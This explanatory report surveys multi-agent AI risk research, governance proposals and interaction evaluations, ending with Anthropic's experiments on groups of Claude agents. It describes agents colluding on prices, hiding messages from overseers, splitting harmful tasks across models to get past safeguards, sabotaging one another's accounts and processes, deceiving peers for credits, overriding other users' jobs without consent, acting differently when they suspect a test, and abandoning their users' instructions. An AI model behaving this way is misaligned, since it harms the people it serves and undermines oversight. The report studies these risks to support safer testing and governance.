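# What multi-agent risk researchers recommend to AI developers and regulators, and what has been adopted

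## What did the researchers recommend, and why is testing one model at a time not enough?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. An assistant that looks for a free restaurant table, checks its user's calendar, makes the booking and cancels it when plans change is an agent, while a chatbot that only recommends a restaurant barely qualifies. Two or more agents whose actions affect one another form a multi-agent system, whether or not anyone planned it. For example, two strangers create a small one when they ask their assistants to book a table on the same Saturday night, because a table booked by one assistant is no longer available to the other. An agent ecosystem is a large-scale multi-agent system made up of all the deployed agents that can affect one another and the tools, platforms and protocols they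 share.

Developers have mostly tested each model alone. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argued that this practice misses risks that arise only when agents interact, and they proposed many remedies. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation involving AI systems, published the report in February 2025. In September 2026 it followed up with a governance memo that came out of a workshop it held with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

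### How two faithful assistants reach a bad result

The researchers give the example of an assistant that could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, let its user decide on the night and cancel the rest. Suppose two users, A and B, each have an assistant that can either book one table or book everywhere. The numbers below are made-up ratings of how well the evening goes for each user. A's rating comes first, and higher is better.

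| | B's assistant books one table | B's assistant books everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| A's assistant books one table | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A's assistant books everywhere | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B's assistant does, A's user gets one more point if A's assistant books everywhere (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1). The same holds for B. So two assistants that serve their users faithfully end up in the bottom right corner, where each user gets 2, although both could have had 3. This happens without either assistant malfunctioning, lying or disobeying. Game theorists call this payoff pattern a prisoner's dilemma, and use "social dilemma" for the wider class of situations in which individual incentives conflict with the common good.

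A tester who runs one assistant alone would see only the left-hand column, where booking everywhere has the highest number in the table. The tester would therefore give the best score to the behaviour that causes the trouble.

A simple rule (one booking per evening) would solve this, and a tester can check it on a single model, but somebody has to know about the joint outcome before writing the rule. Developers also have an incentive not to adopt the rule alone, because doing so moves their own users from 2 down to 1 for as long as the rival's assistant keeps booking everywhere. Hammond and colleagues observe more generally that many multi-agent risks are collective action problems, which private companies acting by themselves will tend to leave unsolved.

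The researchers call the broader claim "Alignment is Not Enough". By alignment they mean that a single AI system acts as its principal, the person or organisation it works for, would want. They argue that agents can be capable, aligned in this sense and very similar in their objectives, and still produce disastrous outcomes together. Some writers use "alignment" more broadly, for a system that does what is good for everyone, and an agent of that kind might well leave the other tables alone. But good intentions aren't enough in every case, as one of the experiments in the report illustrates.

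The experimenters trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which a car pulls to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which (in their set-up) it pulls to the left. They then put both on a simulated two-lane road with an ambulance coming up behind. Both models had the goal of clearing the way, but they blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for two copies without the special training. Either specialised model could have passed a test on its own country's rules. The experiment is a toy, as its designers acknowledge. The models chose from a few discrete moves based on written descriptions of the scene, and the training more or less built in the clash. The result shows that models that would pass a test individually can still fail together, but it provides very little evidence of how often real agents would collide.

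A security study by Jones and colleagues (2024), described by Hammond and colleagues, is probably the evidence most relevant to current testing practice. Developers typically check whether their own model will help with a dangerous task. Jones and colleagues instead split such tasks between two models, giving the difficult but innocent-looking parts to a strong model with strict safeguards and the easy but harmful parts to a weak model with few safeguards. On one task, producing code with security holes, the combination succeeded 43% of the time, while single models succeeded less than 3% of the time. Testing either model alone would have shown only the lower rate. The result concerns misuse, because an adversary directs the work. There is much less evidence that agents combine in this way unprompted.

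The Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), which the Australian government commissioned, also assumes that individually safe and reliable agents do not necessarily form a safe and reliable system. It adds that when the agents belong to different organisations, no single organisation's controls reach all of them.

### Three failure modes and seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by two questions: do the agents share a goal, and do we want them to cooperate?

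Miscoordination means that agents with the same goal fail to work together, as in the ambulance experiment. Conflict means that agents with different goals fail to cooperate and do harm as a result. Technically, when interests partly overlap, any outcome counts as conflict if another outcome would make one party better off and nobody worse off. The 2, 2 corner of the restaurant table is therefore conflict, even though nobody is fighting. The 4, 1 corner is unfair, but unfairness alone doesn't count as conflict, and any other outcome would leave A's user worse off.

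In a larger example of conflict, Piatti and colleagues (2024) had groups of language-model agents share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even agents using the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from running out in only 54% of cases.

Collusion is cooperation between agents that are meant to compete or act independently. The report's best real-world example involves pricing software rather than language models. From 2017, German petrol stations began to adopt software that adjusts prices to local conditions and competitors. Assad and colleagues (2020) found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two stations, and by 9% across all markets with competition. Such software can collude without being instructed to, because it can learn that matching a rival's price is more profitable than undercutting it. The evidence of collusion is indirect, since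 it is inferred from margins, but it comes from prices that drivers actually paid. Collusion also matters for AI safety, because several schemes for controlling advanced AI use one model to check another and fail if the two cooperate. Motwani and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 could get a hidden message past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time.

These numbers come from models that are now several generations old. Hammond and colleagues think general progress will tend to reduce miscoordination, because agents that communicate and reason well can usually agree on who moves where. They don't expect the same for conflict and collusion, which stem from the agents' objectives, because a more capable agent may pursue a harmful objective more effectively. The old failure rates are therefore a poor guide to current models, whose rates could be higher or lower.

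Besides the three failure modes, the taxonomy has seven risk factors, which are mechanisms that can lead to any of them:

- Information asymmetries: one agent knows something that another doesn't, which can lead to deception or a failed bargain.
- Network effects: a small change in some agents, or in who is connected to whom, changes how the whole group behaves.
- Selection pressures: training, competition and users' choices favour agents with bad dispositions, such as deceitfulness.
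- Destabilising dynamics: agents that keep adapting to one another set off feedback loops.
- Commitment and trust: agents cannot make a promise believable, or can make a threat all too believable.
- Emergent agency: a group acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has.
- Multi-agent security: the links between agents open new routes for attack.

The report's list is not exhaustive, and its items overlap. Network effects, the broadest item, include errors that grow as agents pass information along. In one of the report's experiments, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles and answered factual questions about them after each round. Its accuracy fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, though any single rewrite may not look alarming.

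Many agents can also fail in the same way at once because they share a model, training or surroundings, which is called correlated failure. Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so many agents run on the same few models and share their weaknesses. Gu and colleagues (2024) simulated networks of up to a million agents and found that one doctored image could start an attack that spread to all of them, in a number of steps that grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. The Gradient Institute describes a public experiment in which one agent invented a contact list, another created an empty file for it, and the whole group then tried to recover the list, which had never existed.

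The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, a summary posted at the time of publication in early 2025, acknowledged that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 came later. The case for acting rested on a forecast that large numbers of interacting agents would soon be normal.

### What the 2025 report asks for

Hammond and colleagues group their recommendations under evaluation, mitigation and collaboration.

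The researchers recommend interaction evaluations, which place a model among other agents and measure what the group does. They want to know how well models cooperate and where they are vulnerable. They also want tests for dangerous abilities that appear when models interact, such as manipulation, collusion or getting around safeguards, along with open-ended simulations of whole populations. Finally, they call for studies of external validity, meaning how well any of these results predict behaviour in real deployments.

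To reduce the risks, the researchers mainly recommend technical research. One approach is "peer incentivisation", in which agents learn to reward one another for cooperating. It had worked for relatively simple agents in simple environments, but when the researchers wrote, nobody had extended it to agents built on language models. They also recommend research on secure protocols for interactions between agents, ways to keep large networks stable when some members are hostile, and ways to take advantage of the fact that software can be inspected. For example, two programs could in principle read each other's code before making a deal.

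The researchers recommend collaborating with experts in other disciplines. Financial regulators have long experience with fast automated traders, lawyers with harms that have several causes, and biologists with systems that evolve.

A separate chapter makes seven proposals for governance, two of which aim to improve knowledge of the risks. One is that governments and other funders should support research on multi-agent risks through grants, prizes, bug bounties and shared research tools. The other is that multi-agent evaluations should inform decisions about which systems may go into use and which need closer scrutiny, as tests of single models already do. The chapter also describes obstacles to these evaluations. They share the known weaknesses of other AI tests, researchers are still working out which chains of events to test for, and competing developers would have to cooperate on tests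 while guarding commercial secrets. The chapter suggests that governments could help through safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced AI or study its risks, such as the UK AI Security Institute) and through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association.

Two more recommendations concern documentation and infrastructure. Developers already publish a system card with a major model, reporting its tests and safeguards. Hammond and colleagues want two further kinds of document. An "ecosystem graph" would record which products depend on which models and datasets, so that others can see where a single fault would spread. A "reward report" would track an agent that keeps learning after release. The infrastructure they recommend includes agent IDs (identifiers that link an agent to its maker, its operator or the person it acts for), common communication protocols and ways to undo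 an agent's actions. They expect companies to build the parts that make agents more useful, because those parts earn money, but they see a case for public support for monitoring and incident-reporting tools, which earn little.

The next two proposals, restrictions and liability, would need the force of law. The researchers suggest that standards could discourage developers from using training methods that reward deception between agents. They also draw on safeguards from other fields, such as human power to halt an autonomous weapon and the circuit breakers that suspend trading when prices move too fast. They admit two large gaps in such restrictions. A model is hard to recall once its weights are public, and AI systems cross borders faster than regulators do. They also see two difficulties with liability. It may be unclear who is responsible for the harm that even a single agent causes,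 since liability often depends on a failure to take reasonable care, and courts have said little about what a user or developer ought to expect of an agent. When several agents contribute to the harm, responsibility must also be divided. Existing doctrines could help with that, such as joint and several liability, which lets a victim claim the whole loss from any one of the responsible parties, but only once the law has settled who is responsible for each agent.

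The last proposal is societal resilience. Many everyday arrangements work only because people are slow and few. A restaurant can afford to offer free cancellation, for example, because hardly anyone will phone forty restaurants to book one dinner. The researchers recommend finding such arrangements before agents overwhelm them, and designing critical systems to fail gradually.

These proposals read more like a research agenda than a set of rules. Most are things that someone "could" do, and only some specify who. None has a threshold, meaning a measured level of risk at which a developer must stop or a regulator must step in. By contrast, a safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a danger level. Restrictions are the most forceful of the seven proposals, but the researchers write that "it remains to be seen what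 such restrictions should entail". This is fair if they think the evidence is immature, but it leaves regulators with little to write into law.

The 44 authors include employees of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, but the report states that authorship does not imply that a given author, or any author's employer, endorses every claim. The report also acknowledges that it barely discusses the benefits of multi-agent systems, so anyone weighing a restriction would have to look elsewhere for its downsides.

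### From a research agenda to five actions

Some of the demands are older than the report. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance*, its notes on a retreat in California in June 2024, already called for agent IDs, tools for tracking agents' behaviour and sandbox tests with several agents at once. The participants recognised that regulators could not build all this alone and that companies would have to do much of it. After the report, Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* drew a comparison with shipping, where vessels broadcast their identity, position and course. It proposed model registries, unique IDs for AI systems and a central place to report incidents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* extended the argument about testing to monitoring. An action can look harmless when an observer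 examines one agent alone, so anyone watching for dangerous behaviour has to watch the group.

The memo, *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, gathers these threads. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, the announcement of 2 September 2026, gives five areas for action:

- Identify: develop standard agent IDs, model registries and the infrastructure to trace an action back to whoever is accountable for it.
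- Evaluate: develop tests and sandboxes that examine how agents behave with other systems, including conflict, collusion and hostile influence.
- Monitor: watch deployed agents continuously, with automatic containment that works as fast as the agents do.
- Report: create channels for spotting and reporting incidents before they grow into wider failures.
- Incentivise: use liability, insurance and procurement standards to reward responsible behaviour.

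Next to the seven governance proposals of 2025, the emphasis has moved from understanding the problem to operating a system of oversight. Monitoring and incident reporting, which Hammond and colleagues treated as parts of infrastructure, now have headings of their own. Insurance and procurement have joined liability. Research funding has lost its heading, and so have restrictions on development and deployment, the proposal most likely to meet resistance from companies. (Automatic containment would still limit what an agent can do, but only once it is running.)

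Who should carry out the five actions was still under discussion. Eight days after the announcement, the Cooperative AI Foundation held an online seminar on its memo, *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), and the panel's topics included which actors are best placed to carry out each action. The memo came out of a workshop of 40 experts.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), standards bodies and cybersecurity authorities in the United States, Singapore, China and elsewhere now treat interactions between agents as a distinct risk. This recognition does not by itself make anyone responsible for testing for that risk.

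The Gradient Institute approaches that job by asking who controls the agents. If one organisation runs them all, it can inspect, monitor and stop any of them. If several organisations share an environment, they need an agreement and common infrastructure, just as a flight from Sydney to Singapore depends on rules that both countries accept. On the open internet, where there is no central authority, an organisation can tightly restrict its own agent or have it deal only with agents that meet the same voluntary standards. The second option needs identity and reputation systems that are not yet widespread.

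The table below matches the 2025 and 2026 proposals to four kinds of actor. Developers train models, and frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose ones. Deployers put agents to use, often without having trained the underlying model. Safety institutes test and study AI systems, and regulators can make measures mandatory. Where the researchers name no actor, the one listed is inferred from who has the access or authority the measure needs.

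| Proposal | Who would carry it out | Basis for the assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Research support | Safety institutes, with other funders | Hammond and colleagues name governments and other public and private bodies |
| Interaction evaluations | Developers; safety institutes where rivals' agents meet | Hammond and colleagues suggest both |
| New documentation | Developers; regulators if it is to be compulsory | Hammond and colleagues say regulation could encourage or require it |
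| Agent IDs and registries | Developers and deployers attach the IDs; regulators set the standard | Inference: only the deployer knows whom an agent acts for |
| Monitoring and containment | Deployers for their own agents; a shared body across organisations | The Gradient Institute's account of who can reach which agents |
| Incident reporting | Developers and deployers report; a regulator or safety institute collects | Inference: the companies see incidents first |
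| Restrictions on development and deployment | Regulators | Inference: a company that holds back alone loses ground to rivals |
| Liability, insurance and procurement | Regulators, with legislatures and courts; deployers as buyers | Inference: liability needs law, while procurement needs only a customer |
| Societal resilience | Regulators of each sector, such as finance | Hammond and colleagues give governments the task of watching for vulnerabilities |

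## How would a test of interacting agents before release work, and what could it show?

To run an interaction evaluation, a tester chooses a situation, the other agents, their goals and how they can communicate, then repeats the test many times, scores it and compares the scores with a baseline. These choices strongly affect what the test can find. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) illustrates each step with tests of groups in which each agent works for a different person, as many deployed assistants will.

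### One test from start to finish

In one of their four settings, between 4 and 16 researchers each give an agent a list of computing jobs to run overnight. The jobs share a budget that is too small to cover them all. The test needs some scarcity like this, because agents that can all get what they want have no reason to conflict. Each request also has to be within the model's abilities, so that a bad result indicates poor coordination rather than a lack of skill.

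The tester next chooses the other agents. Copies of the same model are the cheapest choice, and a realistic one, since many people may use the same assistant. Copies can also fail in a distinctive way. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine agents, all running the same model, chose between two services. One service could complete six jobs and the other two. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number before choosing, and in others each agent saw a different one. With two of the models, the groups whose members all saw the same number did markedly worse, but a tester who looked only at how often a typical agent picked each service would have seen almost no difference between the two kinds of group.

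*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports a related effect in a choice between two roads. After receiving the same warning, agents running the same model kept avoiding the road that had been less crowded, even though journeys on the other road were long. This is probably because copies of a model reason alike, so each makes the same guess about what the others will do.

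Models from other developers are closer to what an assistant will meet outside its maker's own products, but using them requires access to rivals' models. A tester can also add hostile agents. As Hammond and colleagues point out, an agent may do well among partners who share its objectives and badly among malicious ones, and the usual adversarial tests assume that the attacker is a human user. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an earlier report from the Gradient Institute, suggests planting a faulty or hostile agent to see whether the failure spreads, giving agents contradictory goals, or withholding a critical fact from some of them. (LLM stands for large language model.)

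The tester then sets goals and channels. In the computing test, each agent knows only its own user's jobs and why they matter. Paliskara and colleagues ran some teams with a messaging tool and some without. Teams running Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result with messages and 7% without, and teams running the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 achieved 12% and 2%. But in another of their settings, where patients' agents compete for appointments at a full clinic, silent teams of Opus 5 did better than talking teams, succeeding in 81% of cases compared with about 70%. The silent agents could still read shared patient notes. A result from testing one channel may therefore not hold for others.

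Language models' outputs are partly random, so one run proves little. Paliskara and colleagues ran most of their 77 scenarios 20 times for each arrangement of agents. The agents should have the same instructions and tools in the test as after release. *Risk Analysis Techniques* warns that rewording a prompt or adding a tool effectively creates a different agent.

Scoring only the group or only the individual agents can mislead testers. The group score in the computing test is the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best achievable value. Agents running GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without their consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually had higher group scores than runs of the same scenario without it, so a tester who looked only at the group score would have favoured the models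 that interfered. Testers could also have missed how much of the shared budget was wasted if they had looked only at individual agents. When a group fails, it can be hard to work out what each agent contributed, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists among the unsolved technical questions.

The last step is to compare the team's score with a single agent's, because a score of 30% on its own could mean that the agents coordinate badly or that the problem is hard. Paliskara and colleagues gave all the users' requests to a single agent, which scored 64% with Opus 5 and 32% with Sonnet 5. Splitting the work between agents with different users lowered the score by more than half.

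In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) used the same comparison to measure safety. They asked one agent or a team of nine copies (a project manager and eight programmers) to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening condition. The instructions set a safety goal, catching at least 95% of cases, and a cost goal that was impossible to meet at the same time. They ran each arrangement about 30 times. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. But on another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from a test of one agent, or even from a test of the same team on a different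 task.

### Cooperation with strangers: the Concordia contest

Some of the evaluations that Hammond and colleagues recommend measure how well models cooperate. The most developed early example is a contest held in 2024 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The Cooperative AI Foundation ran the contest with Google DeepMind and several universities, and called it one of the foundation's first steps towards setting evaluation standards.

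Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe the design. Concordia is a text-based simulator in which a "game master" program decides what follows from each agent's action. The contest had five settings:

- friends choosing a pub when each has a favourite and some pubs close without warning
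- merchants haggling over prices
- workers deciding whether to strike, when each would earn more by working while the others strike
- two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders
- contestants on a reality show playing a series of classic dilemmas from game theory.

In each setting an agent could gain by cooperating, but only if it noticed the opportunity and its partners cooperated too. The organisers wrote the partners, which included naive altruists, stubborn agents and agents that cooperate only if others do. They scored each entry in two modes. In "resident" mode, copies of the entry filled most of the seats, which tested whether their cooperation survived a minority that behaved differently. In "visitor" mode, the entry was in the minority and had to adapt to other agents' habits. Real products will face both situations, because a newly released assistant will be in the minority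 while a market leader will mostly meet copies of itself.

The organisers held back 14 scenarios and some of the partners until the final evaluation, so contestants could not tune their agents to them. They also made every team use the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and judged only the software each team wrote around it. This kept richer teams from winning by buying a better model.

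Most of the 25 teams that entered did poorly. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' baseline agent. Scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

Those scores are weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable than Gemma 2. The test's design and one other finding remain more useful. Several teams reported much higher scores on the published scenarios than on the hidden ones, and the organisers suspect that these teams had fitted their agents to the published examples. If a safety test for interacting agents became standard and its settings were public, developers could make the same mistake without intending to cheat.

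### Dangerous abilities and long simulations

A test for dangerous abilities gives a group of agents a harmful task that developers already use to test single models, such as part of a cyberattack. It measures how much more the group can do than its best member. The study by Jones and colleagues, which paired a safeguarded model with a weak one, was a test of this kind. Srinivasan and colleagues cite another example, a 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues in which teams of agents exploited previously unknown software flaws substantially more often than single agents did. Hammond and colleagues also suggest "honeypots", situations in which an agent could cheat the others and has reason to think nobody is watching.

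Tests like these can only find dangers that somebody has thought of. In an open-ended simulation, designers build a world and put agents in it without setting a task, then watch what happens. In a simple version by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), which Hammond and colleagues describe, agents repeatedly played a social dilemma, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Populations of Claude cooperated around 80–90% of the time throughout, while GPT-4 populations began at about 70% and declined.

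In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built a much more elaborate test, a simulated town with more than 40 places, over 120 tools, live news and weather, and a town hall where agents can pass laws with 70% of the vote. Agents that run out of energy die. The rules forbid theft, violence, arson and deception, but the software doesn't prevent them. They ran five towns for 15 days, each with ten agents in the same roles. Four of the towns each used a different model for all ten agents, and the fifth mixed the four models.

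| Model in the town | Agents alive at the end | Thefts, assaults and arson | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 332 votes, 98% in favour |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within four days | Rose quickly until the collapse | Few proposals |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose throughout | Moderate, with real disagreement |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Very few | None |
| All four | 3 | Rose quickly, then levelled off at 237 | The most votes, with little agreement |

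The orderly Claude town also had more confirmed deception than any other town. In 18 cases, an agent begged others for credits, claiming to have none, while the town's ledger showed it still had some. The town had no recorded crimes, so a test that counted only crimes would have missed this deception.

The deception counts also show that automatic scoring can be wrong. Akkil and colleagues used a language model to flag lies in the logs, then checked each flagged statement against the records. In the mixed town, the records confirmed only 12 of the 28 flagged statements as lies. Some of the others were accurate complaints about thefts.

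Akkil and colleagues emphasize most that models behaved differently when placed among other models. Agents running Grok broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when surrounded by other Groks, and in 0.4% in the mixed town. Claude agents committed no violations among other Claudes and three in 8,168 actions in the mixed town. If a model's behaviour depends on its neighbours, then safety results from testing it among copies of itself may not hold elsewhere. But this evidence is weak. Three violations are too few to show that Claude's behaviour changed. The Grok comparison relies on three agents in one mixed town, and the all-Grok town collapsed within days. The experimenters repeated each set-up several times and saw the same broad pattern, but they published figures from only one representative run per town and describe the results as illustrative, not causal. They also used cheaper models,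 because running ten agents for 15 days is expensive. Simulations like these are more useful for identifying behaviours to test for than for measuring how likely those behaviours are.

### What it would cost to test every combination

Suppose ten models are in common use and a typical encounter involves four agents. Several agents may run the same model, so a line-up is any choice of four from ten with repeats allowed, and there are 715 possible line-ups. A developer about to release one of the ten needs only those that include it. With the new model in one seat, the other three seats can hold any combination of the ten models, which leaves 220 line-ups. If the developer tries each line-up in 20 settings and runs each setting 100 times, the total is

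220 × 20 × 100 = 440,000 runs.

At an assumed cost of $2 per run this comes to $880,000, which a frontier developer could afford. But the number of runs grows very quickly with the size of the group. For groups of ten, as in Emergence World, 48,620 line-ups include the new model, and the same plan would take 97 million runs. Even for groups of four, the 220 line-ups become 3,439 if the agents have different roles, say buyer, seller, broker and auditor. All these figures also count each model as one fixed agent, although every deployer adds its own instructions and tools. A new version of any of the ten models would make part of the work out of date.

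Rare failures are a harder problem than cost. If each run has probability *p* of failure and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, and smaller when *p* is higher. So after *n* runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

After 100 runs of one line-up in one setting without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. If the same encounter took place 10,000 times a day after release, it could fail 300 times a day. Lowering that upper limit to one in a million would take 3 million runs without a failure, and the result would still cover only that line-up and setting.

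Pooling the results helps less than it seems to, because it bounds only the average failure rate. If none of the 440,000 runs failed, that bound would be about 1 in 147,000, but the average covers 4,400 combinations of line-up and setting, and one of them could still fail 3% of the time. The runs are also not fully independent, since all the runs in a setting share whatever its designer got wrong or left out.

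For this reason, *Risk Analysis Techniques* recommends deliberately provoking rare failures rather than repeating normal conditions and waiting for them. For example, a tester can cut off a tool, corrupt a message or impose a deadline. This finds more failures per run but doesn't show how often they would happen in ordinary use.

A developer could also save money by testing the line-ups that are likely to occur. If it has a forecast of which agents will meet, perhaps based on market shares, it can draw the line-up for each run at random from that forecast. Then 3,000 runs without a failure would put an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate of the average encounter, however many line-ups are possible. The full plan requires more than 100 times as many runs.

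A developer who samples partners by frequency learns little about unusual line-ups. A line-up that makes up a thousandth of all encounters will appear about three times in 3,000 runs. If it fails every time, the test has a 95% chance of catching the failure. If it fails one time in ten, the chance is only about 26%. Missing it may be acceptable when the harm is small and the line-up stays rare, but an attacker who finds a bad combination can create it deliberately. It therefore makes sense to sample ordinary partners by frequency and choose hostile ones by hand.

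Other methods can reduce the work of testing. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a contest in strategic games whose organisers released a frozen pool of opponents, so that later agents could play against them without a live contest. They chose opponents that play well and seldom cause errors, which makes comparisons cleaner but excludes the erratic agents that a safety tester would want to include. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, 2026) studied methods that choose which agents and tasks to sample next based on the results so far. Lanctot tried them on synthetic data and on agents that play Atari games. These methods may not reduce the number of runs needed to find a rare failure, because they aim to rank agents with as few runs as possible.

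### Would the results hold after release?

The Gradient Institute sees a wide gap between what organisations evaluate before deployment and what happens afterwards, because existing methods rely on simplified simulations.

One difficulty is that a company can't test its agent with counterparties it doesn't know, such as those the agent will meet on an open marketplace. The Gradient Institute suggests building plausible substitutes, which could be copies of the company's own agent, but notes that the results then depend on the company's assumptions about how others build agents. Copies are an especially weak substitute if models behave differently with different models than with copies of themselves.

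The population also keeps changing after release as agents join and leave, developers update models, and agents adapt to one another. Even a small change may matter. In the road experiment, agents running the main model split evenly between the two roads when they received a tip without the warning, but agents running another model, GPT-6 Luna, crowded together. A developer who had tested the tip on only one of these models would have been wrong to assume that the other would behave the same way.

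Agents may also recognise that they are in a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked them to tell which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, a model would rate the one from a test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50%. For each of the three companies with several models in the study, the newest model did best. The study explicitly asked models to make this judgement, and a model working on a task may never consider whether it is being tested.

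It is much less clear whether recognising a test changes what models do. In *SayDo* (2026), an evaluation of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the difference, tests would make models look safer than they are. But the episodes that arouse suspicion may differ in other ways, for example by containing more obvious hazards. In one episode, the model wrote that refusing might be the correct response but that the test probably called for the dangerous action, and went ahead. Knecht and colleagues (2026), cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), tested the effect more directly by adding or removing remarks about being tested in the reasoning of models with public weights. The models' answers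 changed very little, if at all. This doesn't settle the question, because a model may recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning.

A test could also overstate the risk. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences. An agent that wrecks a simulated market might be more careful with a real one. In a group, an agent that suspects it is being tested could tell the others.

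*Risk Analysis Techniques* suggests multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor, with a larger factor for less realistic tests. This is sensible when the test has produced some failures. If it has produced none, the observed rate is zero, and multiplying it still gives zero. A tester would have to multiply the upper bound on the failure rate instead. After 100 runs without a failure that bound is about 3%, so a factor of five gives 15%. Few people would find that reassuring, and the choice of five would be a guess.

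A better answer is to measure how well the tests predict what agents do in use, as Hammond and colleagues recommend. Before release, a developer could record its predictions, such as how often agents will override one another, and compare them with what happens in a small pilot and then in full use. *Risk Analysis Techniques* recommends expanding use in stages like these and investigating any discrepancy before going further. But the comparison needs data on real failures, which the Gradient Institute reports are scarce, partly because companies worry about their reputations.

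The best argument for paying for interaction evaluations is that they can reveal failures, even though they can't prove safety. Unknown partners and rare events weaken the evidence from a clean result, but not from an observed failure. In the clinic test, for instance, agents put urgent patients off. Paliskara and colleagues read the transcripts and changed the instructions, telling the agents to book a visit the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5, above the 84.3% that a single agent had achieved without the new instructions.

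Some test failures deserve less attention than this. The sepsis task, for example, had two goals that couldn't both be met, so some bad outcome was certain, and the size of the gap may not carry over to a real hospital. The cause of the gap is more likely to carry over. Srinivasan and colleagues found that agents in teams checked the whole system less often and tended to treat problems outside their own part as somebody else's job, which could happen in any project that divides up the work. Finding a cause like this gives a developer good reason to fix it before release, even without knowing how often it would do harm. If the tests find nothing, the developer has learned only that these agents, in these settings, didn't fail often enough to be noticed.

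## What have developers' own interaction tests found, and do the results affect releases?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run a range of interaction evaluations and described most of them in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026). In nearly all of these experiments, every agent in a group was a copy of the same Claude model.

### What copies of Claude did together

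In the pricing experiment, three to eight agents acted as competing sellers, each paying the same wholesale price of 10 and trying to maximise its own profit. In the simplest form of this setup, which economists call a Bertrand game, buyers go to the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut one another until prices fall almost to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

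Anthropic also counts the second result as collusion, but matching prices don't prove it. Identical sellers competing hard on price would also end up charging the same price, though it would be close to 10. The size of the margin would show whether the sellers were colluding or competing, but Anthropic doesn't report it. The explicit agreements are much stronger evidence of collusion. A test of one agent could not have produced either result, because both require more than one seller.

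Behaviour that Anthropic had seen in real use prompted another experiment. Three copies of a model were each told to translate the same Python program into a different language. The program was on a machine that all three could change, and none of them knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Each instruction was harmless by itself, and an agent working alone would have had no rival to sabotage.

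Anthropic ran this four-hour test 120 times per model. With Mythos 5, the conflict ended in a truce in 98% of runs. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent locked the others out or the conflict was never settled.

The truce figure makes Mythos 5 look somewhat better than it should, because it covers only how runs ended. In some runs, an agent locked the others out first and reversed this later. Truces also did not always give users what they had asked for. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would favour Rust while appearing neutral, and the losers eventually gave up on their own users' instructions. In other successful runs, involving various models, agents cleaned up their malicious code and asked a human to step in.

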